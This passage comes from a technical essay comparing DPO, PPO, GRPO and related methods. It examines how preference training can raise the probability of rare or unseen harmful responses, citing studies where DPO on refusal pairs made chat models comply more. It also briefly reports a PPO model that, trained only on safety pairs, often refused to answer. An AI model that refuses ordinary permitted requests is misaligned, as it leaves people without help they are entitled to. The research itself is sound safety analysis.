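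As C becomes rarer, an on-policy method samples it less and less, while DPO's fixed dataset contains it as often as it did at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the average DPO push on C is only about an eighth weaker when C is ten times rarer, if the probabilities of A and B have barely changed. Under the reinforcement learning objective, the push is about ten times weaker. Offline training with a negative gradient therefore has an advantage over on-policy training for a harm that the dataset contains.

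A one-in-a-million behaviour, however, will probably be missing from a dataset of ordinary size. A response outside the pair keeps its logit, and its probability changes only because the probabilities must sum to one:

$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx s \, \big[ p(y_l) - p(y_w) \big]$$

Every response outside the pair, harmless or dangerous, gains or loses probability by the same percentage. These responses gain if the dispreferred response is currently more probable than the preferred one. This often happens when the preferred response came from a different model and the dispreferred one resembles what the model in training would write.

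### Mode-seeking or mode-covering?

Researchers disagree about how to classify DPO. Tajwar and colleagues call contrastive methods such as DPO mode-seeking, while acknowledging that they don't optimise the reverse KL divergence. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO minimises a forward KL divergence and is therefore the wrong kind of approximation to reinforcement learning.

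The first claim rests on Lemma 6.2, which compares one training step with a negative gradient to one without. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, and $c_2$ for the strength of the negative term. To first order, the negative term widens the gap between the two responses by an extra

$$\eta \, c_2 \, \big( \|g_l\|^2 - g_l \cdot g_w \big)$$

The proof averages this expression over dispreferred responses drawn from the model. Because the probabilities always sum to one, $g_l$ averages to zero. The second term therefore vanishes, and the expression's average can't be negative, so at least one dispreferred response makes the expression zero or positive. The printed proof has a different coefficient on the first term, but the argument still holds after the correction.

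When each response has its own logit, the bracket equals $1 - p(y_l) + p(y_w)$, which is positive for every pair. The lemma needs the condition of "an appropriate dataset" only because real networks share parameters. If two responses overlap heavily, lowering the probability of one can lower the other's even more.

A second part of the lemma shows that the negative gradient also raises the likelihood of the preferred response if $g_l \cdot g_w$ is zero or negative on average. Two responses that share most of their words will probably violate this condition, and the negative gradient then lowers the likelihood of the preferred response too, which is one way likelihood displacement can happen.

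Tajwar and colleagues use "mode-seeking" without reference to a target distribution. They expect most of the probability taken from a bad response to go to whatever the model already finds most likely. A negative gradient alone does favour likely responses. In the separate-logit model, however, DPO's positive term cancels this effect for responses outside the pair, so a rare harmful response grows by the same percentage as the most likely one, although the most likely one gains more in absolute terms.

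The forward KL claim concerns the loss as a whole. For a pair $(y_1, y_2)$, let $p^*$ be the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$, and let $p_\theta = \sigma(\beta[h_\theta(y_1) - h_\theta(y_2)])$ be the model's prediction of it. Averaged over labels, the DPO loss for the pair is

$$-p^* \log p_\theta - (1 - p^*) \log(1 - p_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(p^*)$$

This loss is exactly a forward KL divergence plus a constant, but its two distributions are over which of two responses a labeller picks, not over which response the model writes. Covering both modes therefore means not being overconfident about the labeller's choice.

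To get from labels to responses, Ji and colleagues consider $K$ samples from the reference model. They turn the model's log-ratios into one distribution over the samples and the rewards into another. As $K$ grows, these approach distributions over all responses, and the forward KL between them is smallest at the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. The reverse KL is smallest at the same point, so in this account the direction of the KL matters only when the network can't represent the optimum.

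Ordinary DPO is further from that setting than the term "forward KL" suggests. It compares two responses at a time, and each pair usually has a single preference label. The label distribution for that pair is then 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, so the loss keeps falling however large the gap between them grows. A model that fully minimised the loss would give the loser zero probability relative to the winner. In this respect, DPO does not preserve modes that are marked as dispreferred in its training data.

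The two classifications are compatible because Lemma 6.2 describes how fast a gap widens in one step, while the forward KL result describes the best compromise for a limited model with many samples. Neither predicts what happens to a harmful response that appears in none of the preference pairs.

Ji and colleagues also propose EXO, which minimises the reverse KL over samples from the reference model. They report that it outperformed DPO and PPO on summarisation, dialogue and instruction following. EXO shows that a method can minimise a reverse KL without on-policy sampling, so the direction of the KL and the source of the data are separate choices. EXO would not help with a harm missing from the samples, and with $K = 4$ samples per set, a response with a probability of 1% appears in only about 4% of sets.

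### Fitting every pair while an unseen harm grows

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which DPO can favour a response that is absent from its preference data. The reference model produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ with equal probability and never produces $y_3$. The data contain one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so a policy that gives 10% to $y_1$, 0% to $y_2$ and 90% to $y_3$ minimises it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't reach that policy, because its optimal policy scales each response's reference probability, which is zero for $y_3$.

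They use the example to complete a theorem that every policy PPO can find by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies minimising the DPO loss cannot be found by PPO in this way. The second claim depends on a zero probability in the example. Language models normally give every response some positive probability. If the reference model does so, any DPO solution that also does so is the reinforcement learning optimum for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and that reward fits the pairs equally well. Under these conditions, and without a limit on the size of the rewards, the two methods have the same set of possible solutions. They differ in which solution training finds, and that depends on how the policy or the reward model generalises.

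A less extreme example avoids the zero and follows ordinary gradient descent from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a poor reply 90% of the time, a good reply written by another model 0.1% of the time, other harmless replies 8.9% of the time, and a dangerous reply 1% of the time. The dataset has one pair, the good reply and the poor one, and the good reply's reward is 5 points higher. With a separate logit for each reply and $\beta = 1$, DPO raises the good reply's logit and lowers the poor reply's by the same amount until it fits the label probabilities exactly. The last two columns show the reinforcement learning optimum under two assumptions about a reward model trained on the same pair.

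| Reply (illustration) | Reference model | DPO | RL, unseen replies scored like the poor one | RL, dangerous reply scored like the good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, in the pair | 0.1% | 6.6% | 12.9% | 5.7% |
| Poor, in the pair | 90% | 39.9% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| Other harmless, unseen | 8.9% | 48.1% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Dangerous, unseen | 1% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 56.6% |

DPO makes the dangerous reply more than five times as common, even though it fits the preference pair perfectly and the dangerous reply never appeared in training. Reinforcement learning does better than DPO if the reward model gives unseen replies a low score. It does much worse if the reward model wrongly gives the dangerous reply a high score, because on-policy sampling would produce that reply and training would reinforce it.

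In a toy experiment by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks, DPO also raised the probability of one response that the data didn't cover, from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model scored some uncovered responses too highly as well, but the KL penalty kept PPO from giving them much probability.

### The coverage theorems

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned such examples into a general result. They objected that the one-pair example allows DPO's learned reward to be arbitrarily wrong and assumes that labellers always agree. Their version assumes that the true rewards are bounded and that DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to a constant, has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model.

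Even this doesn't prevent a leak. The reference model again covers only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let the DPO policy underestimate both rewards by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Each response then gets slightly less probability than it should, and the remainder goes to $y_3$:

$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

With an error of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, $y_3$ receives 63% of the probability. Its reference probability is zero, so the reverse KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. DPO compares the model with the reference model only on responses in the dataset. PPO also compares them on the responses the model is currently producing.

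The theorems express this in terms of coverage. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy, no response is more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as probable as under the reference model. Local coverage requires a similar constant $C_{\text{loc}}$, but only for policies within a certain reverse KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

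$$C_{\text{glo}} \sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\; \text{for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{loc}} \sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\; \text{for reinforcement learning}$$

The local coverage bound is never larger than the global one, because local coverage considers fewer policies. If global coverage fails, some policy consistent with accurate DPO training scores minus infinity. For reinforcement learning, if the reward model's outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's reverse KL from the reference model stays below $2R/\beta$.

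The methods do differ here, but neither bound offers much protection in practice. A language model always technically satisfies global coverage, though only with an enormous constant. A 100-token response in which each token has probability 0.9 already makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least 37,000. The ceiling on reverse KL for reinforcement learning is also loose. Xu and colleagues clipped rewards at 20 and used $\beta = 0.1$, which gives a ceiling of 400. DPO has no such ceiling, yet it reached a reverse KL of only 45 to 69 in separate summarisation experiments by Song and colleagues.

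Average accuracy is also least informative about rare responses. Song and colleagues construct a case in which one response has reference probability $1/n^4$ and an implicit reward that is too high by $n$, while every other reward is exact. The mean squared error is then only $1/n^2$. For $n = 10$, the response occurs once in 10,000 times and its reward is too high by 10, but the mean squared error is 0.01. If all responses deserve the same reward and $\beta = 1$, this error raises the response's probability to 69%. An explicit reward model with the same error would cause the same problem in PPO, unless clipping removed the excess.

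The separate-logit model exaggerates one weakness of offline training, because a real network can apply what it learns from one response to another. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses described by 16 shared features, using preference pairs that covered only 50 of the responses. DPO and reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely, even though it was not in the data. The preferred responses in the data became less likely, so this was a case where likelihood displacement was helpful.

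With the shared features removed and 500 unrelated responses, DPO raised the average probability of the half that the preference data did not cover, whatever its quality. This is puzzling because plain gradient descent on separate logits, starting from a uniform reference model, would lower those probabilities, as the covered logits spread out around an unchanged average. Some detail of the optimiser or the starting point must have mattered. For harmful behaviour, the outcome depends on which features the network treats as shared. Even training on safety data can generalise badly. In some experiments, DPO training on refusals made models refuse less.

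### The SafeRLHF comparison

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each entry has two responses to a question, labels for which is more helpful and which is safer, and a separate judgement of whether each response is safe. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Some runs added supervised training on SafeRLHF's safe responses before the preference training.

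The table reports helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model released with SafeRLHF. The models that scored helpfulness and safety were not used in training. In each round of iterative DPO, the latest model generated new responses, a reward model labelled them, and the latest model then became the reference for the next round.

| Preference training | Extra training on safe responses | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
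|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | no | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO | yes | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | yes | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | yes | −3.27 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | yes | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | no | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO | yes | 4.47 | 99.6% |

From the same starting model, DPO produced a model that gave unsafe responses 44.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for PPO. The extra supervised training cut DPO's unsafe share to 28.2% but hardly changed PPO's. Xu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a difference between the model's own responses and those in the dataset. That fits the calculation for responses outside the pairs. If the model's unsafe answers don't resemble the dataset's, DPO lowers the probability of text the model was unlikely to write anyway.

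The paper's main results table shows a much smaller gap, with 95.8% safe responses for DPO and 99.5% for PPO. The comparison is uneven because the DPO model had the extra supervised training and a filtered dataset, and the PPO model had neither. With Llama 1 as the base, the figures were 93.1% for DPO, 98.6% for PPO and 100% for iterative DPO.

Removing preference pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's share of safe responses from 71.8% to 80.8%, but lowered PPO's from 99.5% to 92.6%. The preferred response in these pairs is only less harmful than the other, yet DPO still raises its relative probability. PPO's share probably fell because the reward model learns degrees of harm from such pairs and can apply them to new responses.

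Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs in which both responses were safe. DPO then reached 95.8% and PPO 94.9%. Offline DPO was therefore no worse than PPO on this data, although the DPO runs appear to have started from the model with extra safety training. PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, against −2.86 for DPO. With only safety left to learn, the reward model scored refusals higher, and the PPO model often refused to answer.

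Tuning could account for part of the main gap between PPO and DPO. PPO trained for five epochs with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while DPO trained for two epochs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The paper has a section on improving PPO through larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model. For DPO, the authors tuned the batch size and, on a separate dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF, also varied $\beta$, with little effect. On that dataset, PPO's reward was already 0.706 without the additions, compared with 0.611 for DPO, and rose only to 0.718 with them. The moving reference model is more of a problem for the theory, because it changes the objective being optimised. As the reference follows the trained model, the penalty does less and less to keep that model close to the original reference.

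The HH-RLHF results also show that on-policy sampling doesn't make up for narrow preference data. Training on only one subset of the pairs lowered PPO's reward from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. PPO still scored higher, but its reward fell more, presumably because its reward model was trained on fewer kinds of response.

The starting model gave unsafe responses to 58% of the test questions, so these experiments concern a common harm. DPO's failure to remove the unsafe responses is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show what either method does to a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses. The remaining differences among the safest models are also hard to interpret, because distinguishing an unsafe rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,000 test responses per model.

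### Which ingredient of on-policy training matters?

Iterative DPO is a useful test of why PPO did better because it keeps the contrastive loss and changes the data. In its first round, the responses came from the model about to be trained but stayed fixed during training, so the round was still offline. The safe share was 86.7%, compared with 71.8% when the same starting model learned from the original pairs. Better coverage of the model's own responses can therefore improve safety without fresh sampling during training, although some of the gain may come from the labels, which a reward model provided instead of people.

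The second round raised the share to 99.7%. It used fresh samples and a new reference model, and either change could have contributed to the increase. As with repeated reward weighting, updating the reference model sharpens the target. In the ideal case, $k$ rounds at temperature $\beta$ lead to the same target as one round at $\beta/k$. An offline run with a smaller $\beta$ and the first round's responses would help to separate the effects of the newer data and the sharper target, but the paper doesn't report one.

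Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful. It was also worse at programming, where PPO was rewarded directly from test cases. On a set of competition problems, PPO solved 22.4%, the supervised model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. Iterative DPO uses fresh samples and a negative gradient, so these are evidently not enough to reproduce everything PPO does.

Tajwar and colleagues' on-policy DPO refreshes its data more often. It samples several responses from the current model, ranks them with a reward model and applies the DPO loss to pairs of higher-ranked and lower-ranked responses. This method did best in their bandit and response-length tasks. They suggest this is because sampling provides coverage and the contrastive loss provides a stronger, less noisy signal than PPO's, but they don't claim it will always beat PPO.

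HyPO, the hybrid method of Song and colleagues, isolates a different ingredient. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty on fresh samples from the current model:

$$\max_\theta \; -\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \big)$$

The fresh samples need no labels and no reward model, because the penalty only checks how probable they are under the reference model. If the theory is right, this should close the gap that the fixed dataset leaves open. On a summarisation task, the penalty made the following difference:

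| Model | Method | Wins as judged by GPT-4 | Reverse KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and wrote better summaries, so part of the benefit of on-policy training comes from applying the penalty to fresh samples. HyPO still won less often than PPO had in comparable experiments, and Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one. HyPO also beat DPO on two chat benchmarks with Llama 3, but the cause of that improvement is less clear because HyPO received an extra penalty on long answers.

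Song and colleagues didn't test HyPO for harmful output, and they warn that it may not address toxic behaviour. The four-reply example suggests why. Of the many models that fit the pair exactly, the one closest to the reference model in reverse KL gives the dangerous reply a probability of 1.6%, compared with 5.4% under ordinary DPO. The reference rate is 1%, so the KL penalty prevents most of the increase. But the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference rate, and no part of the objective pushes an unseen harm below it. Only a reward model that scores the fresh samples and gives harmful ones low scores could do that.

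Generating fresh samples also takes time. On the same eight GPUs, one pass over the chat data took 3 hours with DPO and 18 hours with HyPO. Xu and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most successful commercial assistants used PPO, while DPO often led academic benchmarks. DPO's lower compute requirements may be one reason.

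## When training on refusals made models comply more

*Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), provides the clearest evidence from real models that DPO can make an unseen harmful response more likely. They used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and both began to comply with more of them. They attribute this to likelihood displacement.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

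Let $\pi_{\text{init}}$ be the model before contrastive training and $\pi_{\text{fin}}$ the model afterwards. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the loss has fallen and yet

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \pi_{\text{fin}}(y_w \mid x) \big] \; < \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x) \big]$$

Suppose both responses in a pair start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred response to 1% and the dispreferred one to 0.01%. The loss improves, but about 19% of the total probability has moved to responses outside the pair.

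Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as a rewording of it. They call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

### Experiments with one-word answers

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to small models, long responses or large numbers of training pairs. To rule out the last two causes, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked if the model would say it. After brief supervised training on 1,000 such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one of them. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of answer tokens and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

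| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens of different or opposite meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
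| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred one, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that contradicted the preferred answer.

The table makes the effect look more lasting than it was. It gives the largest fall between any two steps of a run, whereas the definition compares the start with the end. The probability of Gemma's "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.77, but after 100 steps it was still 0.71 higher than at the start, on average. The rise of the opposite token was also brief. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen in all eight stable OLMo runs where "No" was preferred to "Never", by 0.40 on average. By step 25 the largest gain was for "no" with a space in front, and by step 100 nearly all the gains were for such variants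 of "No".

The supervised stage also affected the result. Without it, no contradictory token stood out in OLMo, although "Yes" still became more likely early on in seven of ten Gemma runs. The experiment therefore shows that a contrastive update can make the opposite answer much more likely, at least for a while, but not whether that change would persist with longer training.

### Why the opposite answer gains

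The last layer of a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ has its own list, the unembedding $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Apart from a shift common to all tokens, the log-probability of any third token $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z, \; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

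If the two unembeddings are similar, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, and the remainder may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred token. In a made-up example, each embedding has two numbers. The first represents agreement, and it is lower for "Never" than for "No" because "Never" is a stronger denial. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), and the table shows the effect of moving $h$ by half that difference.

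| Token (illustration) | Unembedding | Inner product with (1, 1) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (dispreferred) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 3 | 10% | 46% |

After training, "No" is 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has improved. But shifting the model away from "Never", the stronger denial, has also made it more likely to agree.

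Displacement here depends on training the hidden embedding $h$. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the preferred token in a single pair cannot lose probability. The same is true when every response has its own logit, so the separate-logit calculations in earlier sections do not capture this danger.

### The CHES score

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every token, and the similarity of these embeddings matters as well. From their analysis, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score of a pair. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and $s_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

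$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - \| s_w \|^2$$

The first term measures how much the model's internal representations of the two responses overlap, and so how strongly lowering the probability of the dispreferred response also lowers that of the preferred one. The second term measures the overlap of the preferred response's representation with itself, which determines how strongly the positive half of the update raises that response's probability. A high score means that the lowering effect is large compared with the raising effect.

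In the theorem behind the score, each pair of token positions has its own coefficient, which can be negative. The score simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one. On average, a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested.

The simplification still worked well in a direct test. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model trained on UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell. In low-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the fall.

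CHES also rises with the length of the dispreferred response, because nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them to the sum. For the safety experiments, Razin and colleagues replaced the sums with averages over tokens. Without this change, the score would probably have flagged many pairs of a short refusal and a long harmful answer, which are the pairs that matter most in a safety dataset.

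### The refusal experiment

The main experiment used SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and two models that already refused most of them, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. When both responses had the same label, a general reward model chose the preferred one. Choosing between them at random instead gave similar results.

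For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In one example, a user asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's responses were a one-sentence refusal followed by an offer to help with something else. After DPO, the model wrote the email.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
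| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training prompts, and Razin and colleagues report similar falls in refusal rates on the test prompts. The test set had only about 65 prompts, but a fall of 41 points is too large to be sampling noise. Llama's non-refusals rose from about 26% to 67% of responses, even though the run was meant only to train refusal. Training with IPO also lowered refusal rates.

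The size of the fall may depend on the training settings. The learning rate was the largest at which the loss still ended lower than it began, 50 times the rate in the one-word experiments. Training also lasted only about 12 updates, with one pass over about 370 pairs in batches of 32. In the one-word experiments, the opposite answer gained early and then faded, so longer training might have restored some refusals here, but it might equally have reduced them further.

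To check which pairs were responsible, the researchers trained separately on prompts with two refusals and on prompts with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The second result is more surprising, because one might expect lowering the probability of two harmful answers to make refusals more likely.

### What prevented the fall

Razin and colleagues compared three changes to the training:

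- They added a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response.
- They replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, each with a refusal preferred to a non-refusal. A varied set of other models had written these responses.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

All three prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

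| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| The same, with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

With filtering, the model refused more often even though the preferred refusals still became far less likely, so filtering appears to have made the displacement harmless without removing it. The supervised term stopped the displacement but did less for safety than filtering. A falling likelihood for the preferred response is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become less safe, because the exact wording of one refusal can become very unlikely while other refusals take its place.

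The filtering result also rests on very little data. Five per cent of the pairs is about 18, less than one full batch, and refusal rates began to fall again when the researchers kept more than 15%. They didn't test a random 5% of the pairs, so some of the protection may have come from training less. But less training can't explain why refusals became more frequent than before, and the separate runs on pairs of the same kind suggest that the pairs themselves caused the increase.

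### Sampling from the starting model gave little protection

The starting model wrote all the responses in the original pairs, so the data had good coverage of what it would say. In the SafeRLHF experiments, replacing the existing pairs with the model's own responses had improved safety. Here, training on human-labelled pairs written by other models produced a safer model than training on the original pairs. Part of that difference could come from the learning rate, which was five times lower for the human-labelled pairs. But training on the filtered pairs also produced a safe model, even though the starting model wrote them and the learning rate was the higher one. The contrast between the responses in each pair seems to have mattered more than which model wrote them.

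This problem is worse for rare behaviour, because more of the pairs contrast two refusals. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $q$ on every prompt, two samples contain one refusal and one harmful answer with probability $2q(1 - q)$, which is 38% for $q$ = 25%, but only 2% for $q$ = 1% and 0.2% for $q$ = 0.1%. Pairs of refusals contain no information about the difference between refusing and complying, but DPO still trains the model to prefer one refusal to the other. Discarding these pairs is easy, but at $q$ = 0.1% it would leave, on average, less than one useful pair from 370 prompts.

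On this dataset, the negative gradient increased the harmful behaviour it was meant to remove. With weighted likelihood training, if both responses are refusals, training on the preferred one raises the probability of a refusal, and no term pushes a similar refusal down. The success of the added supervised term suggests that plain supervised training would have avoided the collapse in refusals, although it would also have taught compliance wherever both responses were harmful.

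Reinforcement learning with a reward model is partly protected from this problem, because the update barely separates two refusals that get nearly the same score. A preference label records only which response won, so DPO pushes near-ties apart as hard as clear wins. Methods that divide rewards by their spread within a small group lose some of this protection, because the division magnifies small differences.

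### Later evidence and proposed remedies

Displacement is well established. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it, and looks for alternatives to DPO's KL divergence that would resist it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on both training and test data, and also attributes it to pairs whose responses are too similar in meaning. These papers confirm that likelihoods fall, which is a weaker finding than a fall in refusals.

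*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that preferred responses can lose probability as part of learning a complex task, such as following general instructions, and that this need not be a fault. The paper's explanation is that preferred responses often lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution, and learning a preference that reflects many different criteria spreads probability away from those peaks. This is a reasonable explanation for benign displacement, and Razin and colleagues agree that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training. It offers little reassurance about safety training, because a model that mostly refuses has its peaks at refusals, so spreading probability more widely can mean complying more often.

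A different explanation is based on how often each response wins its comparisons. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step makes a response more likely when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current model. In the refusal experiment, the compliant answers that became more likely on two-refusal prompts were not in the pairs for those prompts, so this effect did not apply to them.

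*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the starting point as part of the problem. It cites earlier work in which DPO's behaviour depended heavily on the supervised stage before it, and proposes a two-level optimisation as a remedy. The one-word experiments also depended on that stage.

Safety training with DPO can work as intended. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, using pairs in which a refusal was preferred to a compliant answer. After supervised training and then DPO, the models still refused every harmful prompt in the test. DPO also reduced wrongful refusals of harmless prompts to 11%. This fits the view that pairs are safe to train on when the two answers clearly differ.

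But the quality of the refusals fell. After supervised training alone, 32% to 45% of responses to harmful prompts rated medium or high for quality. After DPO, 94% to 95% of refusals rated low. The paper attributes this to DPO rewarding a refusal only for beating the compliant answer, not for being in fluent Hausa. A shift in probability from fluent refusals to clumsy ones would produce the same result, but only measuring the likelihoods could confirm it.

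### Displacement in on-policy reinforcement learning

On-policy training can have a similar effect. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO on maths problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and trains the model to make those that score below the group's average less likely. For each question with both right and wrong answers among eight samples, they made one update from the same starting model and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the right answers.

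For some questions, the right answers became only slightly more likely, and for others they became less likely. Removing the negative gradient usually made the increases much larger. The increases were smallest where the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Penalising a whole answer for one mistake also makes the correct steps it shares with good answers less likely. The theory yields a similarity score much like CHES, computed over groups.

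Yet training on only the right answers lowered average performance by 1.3%, so the negative gradient was useful overall. The proposed fix keeps the negative gradient but weakens the penalty on tokens in wrong answers where it most harms right answers. This improved results in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

The effect was more severe in models that used a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to answer questions over several rounds of search. Between about steps 60 and 120 of one run, reward rose while the likelihood of correct responses fell. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the right documents, so GRPO was penalising good searches because the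 final answers were wrong.

In their theory, penalising an incorrect response lowers the probability of correct ones most when the incorrect response resembles them and the model gives it a low probability. Training against a rare bad response that shares much of its text with good ones can therefore make the good ones less likely too, even when the model sampled the bad response itself.

Adding a penalty stabilised training. The penalty applies only when the likelihood of a response falls, and only to the tokens responsible. It improved average results over ordinary GRPO by 45.2% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% with the 7-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, PPO stays comparatively stable in this setting, so the problem doesn't affect all on-policy methods equally.

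Both GRPO papers tested correctness, and the collapsing search model produced nonsense rather than harmful advice. If displacement moved probability to harmful answers during on-policy training, the reward model could penalise them once the model produced them. In the refusal experiment, the model learned only from responses it had written before training, so nothing penalised the compliant answers that emerged during training.

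## When reinforcement learning stops sampling the bad output

On-policy reinforcement learning can penalise a harmful answer only if the model produces it during training. As the model learns to behave well, it produces fewer harmful answers, so training has fewer to penalise. This is the strongest objection to the idea that on-policy training removes rare harms. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method designed to address the problem.

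### What the gradient does with an unsampled response

REINFORCE estimates its gradient from a batch of $B$ sampled responses:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \big( r(x_i, y_i) - b \big) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward. The sum has terms only for the responses in the batch. A behaviour with probability $p$ appears at least once in a batch of $B$ responses with probability $1 - (1 - p)^B$.

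| Rate of the behaviour | Chance that 1,024 samples contain a case | Updates per batch with a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 1.6 |
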